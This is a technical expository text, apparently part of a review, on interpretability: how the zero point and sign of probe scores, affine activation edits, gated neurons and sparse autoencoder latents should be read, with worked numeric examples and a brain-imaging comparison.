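Matched neutral inputs come closest to isolating the concept, because they share everything else with the text of interest. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) studied how image models respond to written words by placing each word on 96 background images and comparing the results with the same backgrounds carrying a scrambled version of the word's lettering. The difference excludes the effect of the background and much of the visual effect of having marks on the picture.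 Matching is harder for text, because rewriting an irritated email in a neutral tone may also make it more formal.

For a difference of means, zero is usually set at the mean of the examples without the concept, so its meaning depends on which examples the researcher picked. For anger, zero is lower if those examples are serene poems than if they are instruction manuals. Because zero is an average, many of these examples will score below it.

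The reference can differ between groups of texts. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) found that activations group by prompt format, task family or language, and subtracted from each activation the mean of its own group. Suppose that complaints to shops average 6 on the anger direction and recipes average 3.5. A projection of 5 then becomes −1 for a complaint and +1.5 for a recipe. Subtracting group means can therefore change the order of the texts as well as their signs, while subtracting a single shared reference can change only the signs.

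### Why activations lie far from the origin

Activations aren't scattered evenly around the raw origin, so it isn't a natural zero. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) traces this finding back to 2018, when Mu and Viswanath observed that word embeddings share a large mean vector and a few dominant directions, which encode a word's frequency more than its meaning. In 2019 Ethayarajh found a similar lopsidedness, called anisotropy, throughout the layers of language models such as GPT-2. *Kronecker Embeddings* also examined the token embeddings of six large recent models and found that anisotropy varied widely, with GPT-OSS-120B about 60 times as anisotropic as the next model.

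A few entries of the vector can have an outsized effect. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) cite earlier work in which a few dimensions dominated measures of similarity between activations but contributed little to the model's behaviour. This is one reason they centre the activations before computing any of their measures. They also cite a finding that some extremely large entries hardly change with the context and so act as a built-in constant.

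A large offset can determine the sign of a raw score by itself. Suppose the activations at some layer have 4,096 entries and share an offset of length 300. The offset's projection onto a random unit direction will typically have a size of about 300/√4096 ≈ 4.7, and it is as likely to be negative as positive. If the concept moves activations along that direction by only 2 or 3 units, every text gets the same sign whether or not it contains the concept.

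The reason models have such an offset isn't settled. One conjecture involves layer normalisation, which rescales each activation to a standard length before the next component uses it. Without an offset, a weak feature 0.5f and a strong one 5f would be identical after rescaling, because they point the same way. With a common offset b, the vectors b + 0.5f and b + 5f point in different directions, so rescaling doesn't erase the difference in strength.

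In 2023, researchers proposed subtracting the offset as a way to get better steering vectors. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, write each activation as

x = αf + b + v

where f is the feature that the target texts share, α is its strength, b is the common offset and v is whatever is particular to that activation. Averaging over many target texts leaves about αf + b, because the v's roughly cancel. Averaging over a sample of general training text leaves about b. The difference between the two averages is the mean-centred vector, αf.

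Their example with story genres shows how thoroughly the offset can hide a feature. They averaged activations over fantasy, science fiction and sports stories at one layer of GPT-2 XL, then found the words each average pointed towards most strongly. Without centring, all three genres gave the same five words: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". After centring, the fantasy list included "enchanted" and "magical", the science fiction list "interstellar", and the sports list "victorious" and "cheering".

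Mean-centring also improved vectors that make a model perform a simple task, such as naming a country's capital. At one layer of GPT-J-6B, average accuracy over six tasks rose from 29.2 to 45.7 percent. But centring did not help at every layer, and Jorgensen and colleagues found no sign that changes in anisotropy between layers predicted how well it worked, so the offset is probably not the whole explanation.

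The method assumes that general text contains little of the feature. If the feature's average strength there is ᾱ, the subtraction yields (α − ᾱ)f, which points opposite to f when the target texts contain less of the feature than general text. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) uses a smaller baseline, the mean activation over 100 words, to remove what all words have in common. What this baseline removes depends on which 100 words are chosen.

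If a researcher subtracts b when she computes w but takes the dot product of w with an uncentred activation, every score includes the constant w·b. To centre the score, she also has to subtract a reference from the activation.

Subtracting a mean also doesn't help with entries that vary greatly from one text to the next. *Don't Ask* (2026) built probes from 20 to 24 neutral questions, which models answered under two opposing system prompts. In one model, a single entry of the activation accounted for much of the variance. Unless each entry was divided by its variance, the separation between the two poles collapsed or reversed sign over whole ranges of layers.

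### Affine concept editing

The same choice of zero arises when researchers edit activations. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, point out that people use "linear representation" for two different things. A linear function has no constant term, so it is always zero at the origin. An affine function may have a constant term, so its zero can be anywhere. Their general formula for editing an activation v along a concept direction r is

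v' = v − proj(v) + proj(v₀) + αr

where proj(v) is the part of v parallel to r. The formula first removes whatever v has along r, then puts in the amount that the reference point v₀ has, and finally adds the desired strength α, measured from the reference. Everything at right angles to r stays as it was.

Marshall and colleagues define v₀ as the mean activation of examples without the behaviour, and r as the mean activation of examples with it minus v₀. Setting α to 0 then gives the edited activation the average projection of examples without the behaviour, and setting α to 1 gives it the average projection of examples with the behaviour. In the anger example, r runs from 4 to 8, so the irritated email, at 5, has a strength of 0.25 before editing.

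| Edit | Terms used | Resulting projection on w |
|---|---|---|
| None | v | 5 |
| Steering | v + r | 9 |
| Ablation of the direction | v − proj(v) | 0 |
| Ablation followed by steering | v − proj(v) + r | 4 |
| Affine edit with α = 0 | v − proj(v) + proj(v₀) | 4 |
| Affine edit with α = 1 | v − proj(v) + proj(v₀) + r | 8 |

Steering overshoots the angry average because the email was already somewhat angry. The researcher uses ablation to remove anger, but it moves the email to 0, which is as far below the calm texts as the angry texts are above them. In units of α, this sets anger to −1. If she then adds r to bring anger back, the email only reaches the level of the calm texts.

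Marshall and colleagues give two reasons not to treat the origin as "concept absent". Typical activations are often far from the origin, and models typically show most behaviours to some degree. For example, a model trained to be polite produces polite text by default, so neither its average activation nor the origin need correspond to a lack of politeness. They also found that edits relative to the origin can move activations into regions where the model produces nonsense, while the affine version of the same edit left the text coherent.

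Zero sometimes does mean that a feature is absent. Researchers have reported, for example, that most harmless prompts project close to zero on a refusal direction. In such a case proj(v₀) is about zero, and the affine formula reduces to ordinary ablation. But this result covers only one direction, so a researcher would have to check any other direction separately.

*MAxBench* (2026) offers some evidence that location also matters when a concept is represented by several directions. It compared methods whose directions pass through the origin with methods that shift them to the mean of activations related to the concept. On the model Gemma-3-1B, the shifted versions scored consistently higher. A crude baseline that ignored the fitted directions and sampled points all around the concept's mean also beat various origin-based methods and came fairly close to the shifted ones. For this model,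 knowing where a concept's activations lie was therefore more useful than knowing the directions along which they vary.

An affine zero is still a convention. When α = 0, the email is as angry as the average calm example, which may contain some anger.

### Scores that must sum to zero

Researchers often compute vectors for a whole family of concepts at once and use the family's own average as the reference. Let μ₁, …, μ_K be the average activations for K concepts, and let m be the mean of those averages. The vector for concept k is

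c_k = μ_k − m

Adding up all K vectors gives

c₁ + … + c_K = (μ₁ + … + μ_K) − Km = 0

It follows that, for any activation h,

c₁·h + … + c_K·h = (c₁ + … + c_K)·h = 0

At every token, the scores of all concepts sum to zero, so whenever one is positive, at least one other must be negative. This would be true even if h were a list of random numbers. The existence of negative scores is therefore not evidence that the network suppresses anything.

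Suppose anger, sadness and calm each have their own axis, so that none opposes another. We ignore the common offset for now and set the class means to (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3). Their mean is (1, 1, 1), and subtracting it gives the centred vectors (2, −1, −1), (−1, 2, −1) and (−1, −1, 2).

| True strengths (anger, sadness, calm) | Anger score | Sadness score | Calm score |
|---|---|---|---|
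| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 0, 0 | +6 | −3 | −3 |
| 3, 3, 0 | +3 | +3 | −6 |
| 3, 1, 1 | +4 | −2 | −2 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When anger alone is present, sadness and calm both score −3 although they are only absent. When sadness is also present, the calm score falls to −6, as if calm were more strongly suppressed. The anger score halves, even though anger is as strong as before. In the fourth row, sadness scores −2 even though it is present. The scores can't distinguish a text with all three concepts at full strength from one with none.

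A common offset in the activations makes this worse if it overlaps with the vectors. With an offset of (10, 4, 4), a text containing none of the concepts scores +12 for anger and −6 for each of the other two concepts, and the scores still sum to zero.

Many researchers rescale concept vectors to length 1 so that the scores are comparable. The plain sum then need not be zero, but a weighted one is. If u_k = c_k/‖c_k‖, then

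‖c₁‖(u₁·h) + … + ‖c_K‖(u_K·h) = 0

For example, the vectors (4, 0), (0, 3) and (−4, −3) sum to zero and have lengths 4, 3 and 5. With the vectors rescaled to unit length, the activation (1, 1) has scores of 1, 1 and −1.4. These scores add up to 0.6, but weighting them by the original lengths gives 4·1 + 3·1 − 5·1.4 = 0. Since the weights are all positive, if one score is positive, at least one other must still be negative. Cosine similarity also divides every score by the length of h, which doesn't change the signs. Projecting the same unwanted directions out of every vector before any rescaling also keeps the sum at zero, because the projection of zero is zero.

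The size of the forced negative scores depends on the number of concepts in the family. If K vectors of equal length sum to zero and every pair has the same cosine similarity, that similarity must be −1/(K − 1). *Neural Collapse Terminus* (2023) notes that this is also the lowest value possible for K vectors at equal angles. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) found that trained classifiers can approach this arrangement, with their centred class means becoming more equal in length and angle as training continues. With three concepts, the cosine is −0.5. With 171, the size of the mean-centred emotion family that Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues built in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), it would be about −0.006.

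If the concepts in a large family are arranged this evenly, the constraint alone can't produce a strongly negative score. But scores for related concepts tend to rise together. If 100 of 171 equal-length vectors score +0.1, the remaining 71 must average −0.14.

The choice of family also moves zero. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) subtracts the mean across just six emotions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Four of these are unpleasant. Suppose the six differed only in pleasantness, with those four at −1, surprise at 0 and happiness at +1. The family mean would be −0.5, and a neutral text at 0, scored relative to that mean, would get +0.75 for happiness and −0.25 for sadness. The text would look slightly happy because most of the family is unpleasant. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning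 from Images Alone* avoids a related problem. It compares only 200 classes of image with their names, but centres the image vectors over all 1,000 classes so that the choice of 200 doesn't move the reference.

Subtracting a neutral baseline from every class mean before centring has no effect, because the baseline cancels: (μ_k − n) − (m − n) = μ_k − m. Projecting out the global mean instead of subtracting it can also leave the zero-sum constraint in place. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) removes only the part of each class mean that is parallel to the global mean. If all classes count equally in the global mean, the class means sum to K times that mean, so the projection removes their sum entirely and the resulting vectors again sum to zero.

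Emotion scores can all be positive at the same time if the reference comes from outside the set of emotions. For example, *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) averages activations over stories for each emotion and projects out directions estimated from 40 neutral stories, without subtracting the mean across emotions. The drawback is that every emotion vector keeps whatever emotional stories share and neutral ones lack.

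The zero point is similarly arbitrary in classifiers with several classes. A softmax probe computes one score per class and turns the scores into probabilities that depend only on the differences between them. Scores of 2, 1 and −1 give the same probabilities as 7, 6 and 4. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) notes that adding the same vector to every class's weights therefore changes nothing, and treats centring the weights (subtracting their mean across classes) as optional. Centring makes the scores from the weights sum to zero, though they may all have been positive before. Because this can change the sign of a class's score without changing the probabilities, the sign of a single score means nothing by itself.

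### Similar disputes in brain imaging

Brain researchers have argued for years about negative correlations that their baseline may have created. In resting-state imaging, they measure how strongly the signals of different brain regions correlate while a person lies in a scanner. Breathing, movement and blood pressure affect the whole brain at once, so many researchers first use regression to remove the global signal, which is the average over all measured points. In 2005 a well-known study reported that two large brain networks were negatively correlated. Murphy and Fox (2017), in *Towards a consensus regarding global signal regression*, recount how two 2009 papers, one led by each of them, drew opposite conclusions about the method.

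Murphy's group and Fox's group both accepted that, after global signal regression, the regression coefficients between any chosen region and all points in the brain average exactly zero, so if some are positive, others must be negative. Murphy's group concluded that researchers should not use the method. Fox's group found that the method gave a better match to anatomy, and that the negatively correlated networks had features the arithmetic couldn't explain.

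The later evidence is mixed. Simulations show that the regression can create negative correlations between regions that had none. But some studies found negative correlations without it, and in rats one such correlation disappeared under anaesthesia even when researchers applied the regression. In their joint paper, Murphy and Fox agree that the regression guarantees some negative values but doesn't determine where in the brain they fall or whether they recur across people. Mean-centring a family of emotion probes likewise guarantees that some emotion will score negative, but if the same emotion repeatedly does so on the same kind of text, the pattern may be informative.

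Murphy and Fox do not think any one reference reveals the true state of the brain. They compare the problem to EEG, where clinicians view the same recording relative to the average of all electrodes, to neighbouring electrodes or to one on the ear, depending on what they are looking for. Repeating an analysis with and without global signal correction can show which results depend on it, although Murphy and Fox add that this dependence alone doesn't make a result an artefact.

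A baseline can also be wrong because it includes activity of its own. Stark and Squire (2001), in *When zero is not zero*, found that the medial temporal lobe, a region involved in memory, was substantially more active while people rested than during several simple alternative tasks. The same memory task could therefore appear to decrease activity in this region when compared with rest, and to increase it when compared with one of those tasks.

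Marquardt, De Weerd and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback contribution to surface motion perception in the human early visual cortex*, traced a negative response to its baseline by experiment. They showed people a bright grey disk with a wedge missing, on a dark textured background. A brighter image would normally raise the signal in visual cortex, but in the area corresponding to the inside of the disk, the signal fell by about 3 percent. On a plain background of the same average brightness, the same disk raised it by about 1 percent. Marquardt and colleagues conclude that the texture had kept the signal high during the rest periods, so covering it with a plain surface produced a drop. This doesn't settle whether the drop also reflects less local neural activity. The comparison of backgrounds had only two participants, but a further test on one person fits the explanation, since the texture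 alone raised the signal by roughly 3 percent compared with a plain screen, about as much as the disk had lowered it.

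## What negative values mean in single neurons and learned features

Zero is less arbitrary for a single neuron than for a probe, because a neuron with an output of zero adds nothing to the residual stream. A negative output doesn't necessarily mean the neuron is suppressing something, since whether it raises or lowers a feature also depends on its output weights. In many recent models, one could reverse the signs of both a neuron's output and its output weights without changing what the model does.

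### From ReLU to gated neurons

A neuron in an ordinary MLP layer computes a weighted sum of the residual stream's entries, called its pre-activation z. It applies an activation function to z, multiplies a fixed output vector by the result, and adds that to the stream. Three common activation functions are

ReLU(z) = max(z, 0)

GELU(z) = z·Φ(z)

Swish(z) = z·σ(z)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and σ is the function that logistic regression uses. Swish is also known as SiLU.

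| Pre-activation | ReLU | GELU | Swish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.95 | 1.76 |
| −0.5 | 0 | −0.15 | −0.19 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.16 | −0.27 |
| −3 | 0 | −0.004 | −0.14 |
| −6 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.01 |

GELU and Swish, unlike ReLU, can output slightly negative values, down to about −0.17 and −0.28 respectively. As the input becomes more negative, their outputs return towards zero, so a neuron with a pre-activation of −6 has less effect on the residual stream than one with −1.

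Many recent language models, including Llama, OLMo and Gemma, use gated neurons, whose outputs can be strongly negative. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe a Swish-gated neuron as having three weight vectors. Two of them, w_gate and w_in, read from the residual stream x (after normalisation), and the third, w_out, writes to it. The neuron's output is

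a = Swish(w_gate·x) · (w_in·x)

and it adds a·w_out to the stream. The Swish factor can barely go below zero, but the linear input w_in·x can take any value.

Suppose a neuron's gate input is 2 and its linear input is −3. Swish(2) is about 1.76, so the neuron's output is about −5.3. Its effect on a feature with direction f is this output times w_out·f. If that dot product is −0.5, the neuron raises the feature by about 2.6. The table shows some other cases.

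| Gate input | Linear input | Neuron's output | w_out·f | Change in the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −3 | −5.3 | −0.5 | +2.6 |
| 2 | −3 | −5.3 | +0.5 | −2.6 |
| 2 | 3 | +5.3 | −0.5 | −2.6 |
| −1 | −3 | +0.8 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| −5 | −3 | +0.1 | −0.5 | −0.05 |

In the last two rows, the output is positive because both inputs are negative. A researcher who looked only at the output column would misread the direction of the effect in every row except the second.

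These changes are relative to a neuron that adds nothing. If this neuron's output is typically −8, it typically raises the feature by 4. An output of −5.3 raises the feature by 1.4 less than that, so the neuron lowers the feature relative to its own average.

### Why the sign of a gated neuron is arbitrary

Flipping the signs of both w_in and w_out leaves the neuron's contribution to the stream unchanged:

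Swish(w_gate·x) · (−w_in·x) · (−w_out) = Swish(w_gate·x) · (w_in·x) · w_out

In the example, the flipped neuron has an output of +5.3 and a dot product of +0.5 with the feature, so it still raises the feature by 2.6. The two versions of the model produce exactly the same text. The sign is ambiguous in the same way as the sign of a principal component, so neither version is more correct than the other.

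ReLU neurons don't have this symmetry. Flipping the sign of the input weights would change a pre-activation of −3 to 3, and the output from 0 to 3. No change to the output vector could undo this for all inputs. The gate of a gated neuron has a fixed orientation for the same reason. With a Swish gate, for example, an input of 2 gives 1.76, while −2 gives −0.24.

The flip doesn't change the relation between w_in and w_out, which Gerstner and Schütze use to classify neurons. If the two vectors point in similar directions, the neuron strengthens what it detects, and they call it an enrichment neuron. If they point in opposite directions, as in the neurons that Elhage and colleagues noticed, it is a depletion neuron. Across 12 models, Gerstner and Schütze found that the median cosine similarity between w_in and w_out was positive in the early layers and negative in the last ones, so later layers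 tend more towards depletion.

A depletion neuron is a good candidate for suppressing a feature, but its weights alone don't establish that it does so on a particular input. Take a neuron with w_in = f and w_out = −f, both of length 1, and a gate at right angles to f. If the stream has a projection of s on f, the neuron changes the projection by −Swish(g)·s, where g is the gate input. With g = 2, it changes a projection of +1 by −1.76 and a projection of −1 by +1.76, so the same neuron lowers the feature in one context and raises it in another. With g = −1, the Swish factor is negative, and the neuron weakly amplifies the projection, whatever its sign.

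### The negative pre-activation experiment

Researchers have often described neurons by the inputs that give them large positive pre-activations, which made sense for ReLU neurons. In *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested whether newer models use negative pre-activations. In their main experiments, they intervened on the gate's pre-activations in three models with gated neurons, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B v0.3 and Qwen3 8B Base.

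To find neurons with unusually distributed pre-activations, Kong and colleagues collected each neuron's pre-activations on Wikipedia text, rescaled them to mean 0 and variance 1, and computed their Wasserstein distance from a normal distribution. This is roughly the average distance the values would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Neurons with a large Wasserstein distance also tend to give very different values for similar inputs. In each layer, they took the 1 percent of neurons with the largest distance and replaced their negative pre-activations with zero. Since Swish(0) is 0, these neurons then added nothing to the stream wherever their pre-activations would have been negative.

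One control applied the same change to a random 1 percent of neurons. A second applied it to the neurons with the smallest distances, using as many as it took to raise perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by the same amount. This took between 20 and 50 percent of the neurons in each layer, depending on the model.

Kong and colleagues then measured how often each model gave a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. They used a test called Targeted Syntactic Evaluation, on which guessing would score 50 percent.

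| Model | Unchanged | Selected 1% | Random 1% | Matched for perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4 | 55.2 | 84.1 | 85.9 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 84.6 | 54.6 | 84.5 | 87.2 |
| Qwen3 8B Base | 84.8 | 78.6 | 84.7 | 82.4 |

Two of the models dropped nearly to chance. On a broader grammar test, the drops were only 2 to 5 points. On eight tests of reasoning and knowledge, Llama showed the reverse pattern, and the matched control added about 11 points of error while the selected neurons added about 4. Kong and colleagues conclude that the negative values of the selected neurons are especially important for grammar. The evidence is weaker for Qwen, because the selected neurons also did slightly more damage than the matched control on the eight other tests, averaging about 2.0 points against 1.7.

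A further experiment reversed the sign of the negative values after the activation function, so that −0.2 became +0.2. Reversing them in 2 percent of neurons raised perplexity from 6.5 to 2,277, while removing them from the same share of neurons only doubled perplexity in Llama and Mistral. Removing the neurons' positive values was worse than removing their negative values, but not as bad as reversing the negative values.

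Some of this difference is expected, because removing a contribution c changes the stream by −c, while reversing it changes the stream by −2c. Perplexity is the exponential of the model's average loss, so a doubling adds about 0.7 to the loss, and a rise from 6.5 to 2,277 adds about 5.9. The second increase is more than eight times the first, but even if damage grew with the square of the change, it would only have been four times as large. The signs of these small values clearly matter to the rest of the network.

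A neuron in a smaller model, Pythia 1.4B, suggests what negative values might do. Kong and colleagues looked for pairs of tokens that were similar as inputs to this neuron but far apart in pre-activation. The tokens were mostly function words, such as "for" and "the". In eight of the ten most extreme pairs, both pre-activations were negative, but one was much more negative than the other. The model uses GELU, so the very negative pre-activation produced an output near zero, while the mildly negative one produced an output visibly below zero. Treating all negative values as "inactive" would hide this difference.

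Kong and colleagues also found that removing the negative values did more damage in layers with more of these doubly negative pairs. They treat this result as only suggestive, because setting negative values to zero erases the difference between two negative values but only shrinks the difference when one value is positive.

### Neurons that encode absence

A positive output can also depend on something missing from the input. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) studied this in image classifiers. For example, a classifier can become more confident that an image shows an Irish setter if it finds no features of the Sussex spaniel, a similar-looking dog. The paper defines a neuron as encoding the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input would lower the neuron's activation. The definition is relative to an input, so a neuron could encode the absence of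 a concept in some images and not in others.

A neuron that is active when a concept is missing is easy to build. It needs a negative weight on something that detects the concept and some source of positive input. For example, its pre-activation could be the strength of the setter features minus twice the strength of the spaniel features, followed by a ReLU.

| Setter features | Spaniel features | Pre-activation | Output |
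|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −2 | 0 |

The spaniel features inhibit the neuron in the second and fourth rows, and in the third there is nothing to inhibit. All three rows look the same after the ReLU, so Hesse and colleagues look at values from before the activation function.

Standard methods for explaining neurons tend to miss these cases. Feature visualisation searches for the input that activates a neuron most strongly, which for the neuron above would contain no spaniel features. Attribution methods estimate how much each part of an image contributed to the output, but a picture of a setter usually contains no spaniel snout that could receive a negative score. Hesse and colleagues propose searching for the input that minimises the pre-activation, and computing attributions for the class "setter" on pictures of other things. They tested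 both on a small hand-built network that detects rightward motion only when there is no leftward motion, as certain neurons in fruit flies do. The usual methods showed only the rightward motion, while the modified ones also showed that leftward motion inhibits the output.

They report that encoded absences are common in image classifiers and that taking them into account improves methods for removing a model's biases. They also caution that attributions are noisy, so a negative one does not prove that a neuron encodes an absence. A probe for "setter" may give a neuron a positive weight because spaniels inhibit that neuron, so the probe's score can fall when a spaniel appears in the image, even though the setter is still there.

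### Why sparse autoencoders can't return negative strengths

Because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, researchers look for cleaner features with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder first computes a list of strengths z from an activation x, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from them:

z = A(Wᵀx + c) and x̂ = Dz + b

Here A is an activation function that sets most entries to zero. W, D, b and c are learned, and each column of D is the direction of one learned feature, or latent. In the standard versions, A also prevents negative strengths. ReLU sets negative values to zero, JumpReLU keeps values above a threshold and sets the rest to zero, and TopK keeps only the k largest values.

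Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, trace ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK to classical sparse coding, which looks for strengths that rebuild the activation well while penalising the use of many of them. A single step of a standard optimisation method for this problem gives an encoder of the form above, and the choice of penalty determines A. The penalties that lead to these three functions favour sparse strengths and also rule out negative ones. Sparsity doesn't require strengths to be non-negative, and classical sparse coding allowed negative values.

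Because latents in a standard sparse autoencoder cannot be negative, a zero doesn't distinguish between a feature's absence and the presence of its opposite. Suppose a latent's direction points from "man" to "woman". Its strength is positive for a sentence about a woman, but zero for a sentence about a man or about granite. To represent "man" along the same line, the autoencoder needs another latent with the opposite direction. A zero is therefore not evidence of suppression or opposition, and a researcher interested in the opposite has to check whether it has its own latent.

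When all latent strengths are zero, the rebuilt activation equals b, so each latent describes a departure from b rather than from the origin.

### One signed feature or two separate ones

AbsTopK, Zhu and colleagues' alternative to TopK, keeps the k values with the largest absolute size and preserves their signs. Given (3, −5, 1, −0.5) and k = 2, TopK returns (3, 0, 1, 0) and AbsTopK returns (3, −5, 0, 0). In one of their examples, a single latent is positive at "man" and negative at "woman" in otherwise identical sentences.

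In tests on four language models, AbsTopK autoencoders reconstructed activations more accurately than TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders at most levels of sparsity. The latents were also used to steer two of the models towards refusing harmful requests. At one layer of Qwen3-4B, steering raised the score on a safety benchmark from 17.0 to 81.3 with AbsTopK, 79.1 with JumpReLU and 78.2 with TopK. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 77.3 to 75.9 with AbsTopK, 75.0 with JumpReLU and 75.2 with TopK. The results were closer between AbsTopK and a plain difference of means. Across four combinations of model and layer, the difference of means had the better safety score in three, and AbsTopK preserved general knowledge as well or slightly better in all four. Most of these gaps are below one point, so they are weak evidence about which method is better.

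*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed number k with learned thresholds. Each latent has a gate value that depends on how far the activation extends from b along the latent's direction. The latent's strength is positive if the gate value is above an upper threshold. It is negative if the gate value is below a lower threshold, which indicates the opposite end of the direction. In the dead zone between the thresholds, the strength is exactly zero and the latent is off.

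A sign-aware autoencoder should need fewer latents than a non-negative one. If a fraction p of N features come in exactly opposite pairs, one latent can represent each pair, so N(1 − p/2) latents are enough for all N features. Wieciech and colleagues first tested this on synthetic data with 128 signed axes. A sign-aware autoencoder with 128 latents was as accurate as a non-negative one with 256, while a non-negative one with 128 had about 30 percent more error.

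They then used activations from two language models, Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B, at three locations in each. With about 64 latents active per token, a sign-aware autoencoder with 16,384 latents explained almost the same share of the variance as a non-negative gated one with 32,768. The differences ranged from −0.8 to +2.2 percentage points. The share of dead latents, which never become active, was 35 to 82 percentage points lower in the sign-aware autoencoders.

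At the MLP output of Pythia-1B, with 32,768 latents each, the methods compared as follows.

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-aware gated | 74.1% | 0.8% |
| Non-negative gated | 71.1% | 73.7% |
| AbsTopK | 66.6% | 0.0% |

The AbsTopK version had a different kind of encoder, so the table compares whole methods and doesn't isolate the effect of the thresholds. The full-width version of the sign-aware method explained none of the variance, on average, on the residual stream of SmolLM3-3B. Runs that reset the thresholds of dead latents during training did not fail this way.

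The case for signed latents is less convincing on meaning. Wieciech and colleagues sampled 150 latents that were active on both sides and had two language models judge the texts that activated each side, without telling them which method the texts came from. Of the 135 latents on which the judges agreed, only 2 (1.5 percent) had sides with opposite meanings. In 64 percent, the two sides were unrelated, about the same as the 65 percent for texts from randomly paired latents. The result for AbsTopK was similar, with 59 percent unrelated, which suggests that the latent for "man" and "woman" is an exception.

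The judges' agreement was moderate, and they could make at least partial sense of both sides for only 36 percent of the latents. But they correctly labelled all four test items with known opposites. Wieciech and colleagues point out that the training objective rewards accurate reconstruction with few active latents, and nothing in it favours pairs that a person would call opposites.

An autoencoder can save space by putting two unrelated features on one latent, but this can make its reconstruction less accurate. If two equally common features never occur together and their directions have a cosine similarity of c, which is zero or negative, the best single line through both leaves a fraction (1 + c)/2 of their squared length unexplained. This loss rises from zero for exact opposites to half for features at right angles. Features A and B from the earlier example, with a cosine of −0.6, would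 lose 20 percent, which may be acceptable if latents are scarce. A negative strength would then mean that B is present, and would not be evidence that A is suppressed.

Interventions gave a more favourable result for signed latents. Wieciech and colleagues pushed each latent to a high positive value and then to a strongly negative one, and measured how each push changed the probability of every possible next token. They scored each latent by the negated correlation between the two sets of changes, so a score of 1 means exactly opposite effects. Sign-aware latents averaged 0.83. Pushing the activation in both directions along random lines scored between −0.35 and −0.49, because both pushes disturbed the model in similar ways. Pairs of non-negative latents with nearly opposite directions did no better, scoring between −0.38 and −0.71.

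The two ends of a signed latent usually have opposite effects on the output, even though their meanings are usually unrelated. For example, if one end represents legal language and the other represents the month of May, pushing the latent towards May makes "April" more likely and "plaintiff" less likely, and pushing it towards legal language does the reverse. A researcher who saw only these effects might conclude that the model treats May and legal language as opposites.

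Two separate latents are the safer choice when it isn't known whether two concepts are opposites, and even true and false don't always lie at opposite ends of one direction. Each latent then has its own examples and its own label. If a text contains both concepts and their directions aren't exactly opposite, two latents can record both, while a single signed latent returns one number that may be close to zero. If the directions are exactly opposite, the concepts cancel in the activation and no autoencoder can recover them. In a toy experiment with truly opposite pairs, sign-aware autoencoders represented each pair cleanly with one latent only when one pair was active at a time. When two or more pairs were active at once, fewer than 5 percent of pairs had a clean latent of their own.

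### One direction read by sign and by magnitude

Two features can also share a direction without being at opposite ends of it. This happens in a small text classifier, built for an interpretability puzzle, that predicts eight yes-or-no properties of a short text, such as whether it mentions food, a colour or a country. Linear probes on a 64-neuron layer detect seven of the eight almost perfectly. The linear probe for countries does no better than guessing, ranking a text that mentions a country above one that doesn't 49 percent of the time. A small non-linear probe on the same activations does so 99 percent of the time.

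Most of the information about countries lies along the food direction. The sign of the score on this direction indicates whether the text mentions food, and its distance from zero indicates whether the text mentions a country.

| Score on the food direction | Food | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Far above zero | yes | no |
| Slightly above zero | yes | yes |
| Slightly below zero | no | yes |
| Far below zero | no | no |

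Ranking texts by the squared food score alone separates those that mention a country from those that don't with 98 percent accuracy. Mentions of foods and countries are statistically independent in the data, so this accuracy doesn't come from a tendency for them to appear together.

A researcher with only a food probe would see some texts at −3 and others at −0.2, and might well say that the model suppresses food more strongly in the first group. In fact neither group mentions food, and the difference is that the second group mentions a country. A network can easily make use of such a code. One ReLU neuron that reads the score s and another that reads −s together give

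ReLU(s) + ReLU(−s) = |s|

so the next layer can recover the magnitude with two neurons. A puzzle model can't tell us how common this arrangement is in large language models. But it does show that a linear probe can fail to find a feature that the network represents clearly, and that the size of a negative score can carry information about a different concept from its sign.

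## Adding up contributions from many components

A probe score of zero can mean that no component wrote anything along the probe's direction w, or that several components made large contributions that cancelled. The score alone doesn't show the individual contributions. A component with output o contributes w·o, which has a definite sign even where the outputs of gated neurons don't.

### Three reports of the same contributions

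Suppose six components write to the stream before the probe reads it, and b is zero. Here are their contributions to the scores of four texts.

| | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Text 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | +0.1 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Head A | 0 | +4 | +3 | −0.2 |
| Head B | −0.1 | +1.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| First MLP | +0.1 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Head C | 0 | −5 | −5 | −0.4 |
| Second MLP | −0.1 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.2 |
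| **Net sum** | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| **Positive total** | +0.2 | +6 | +3 | 0 |
| **Negative total** | −0.2 | −6 | −5 | −2 |
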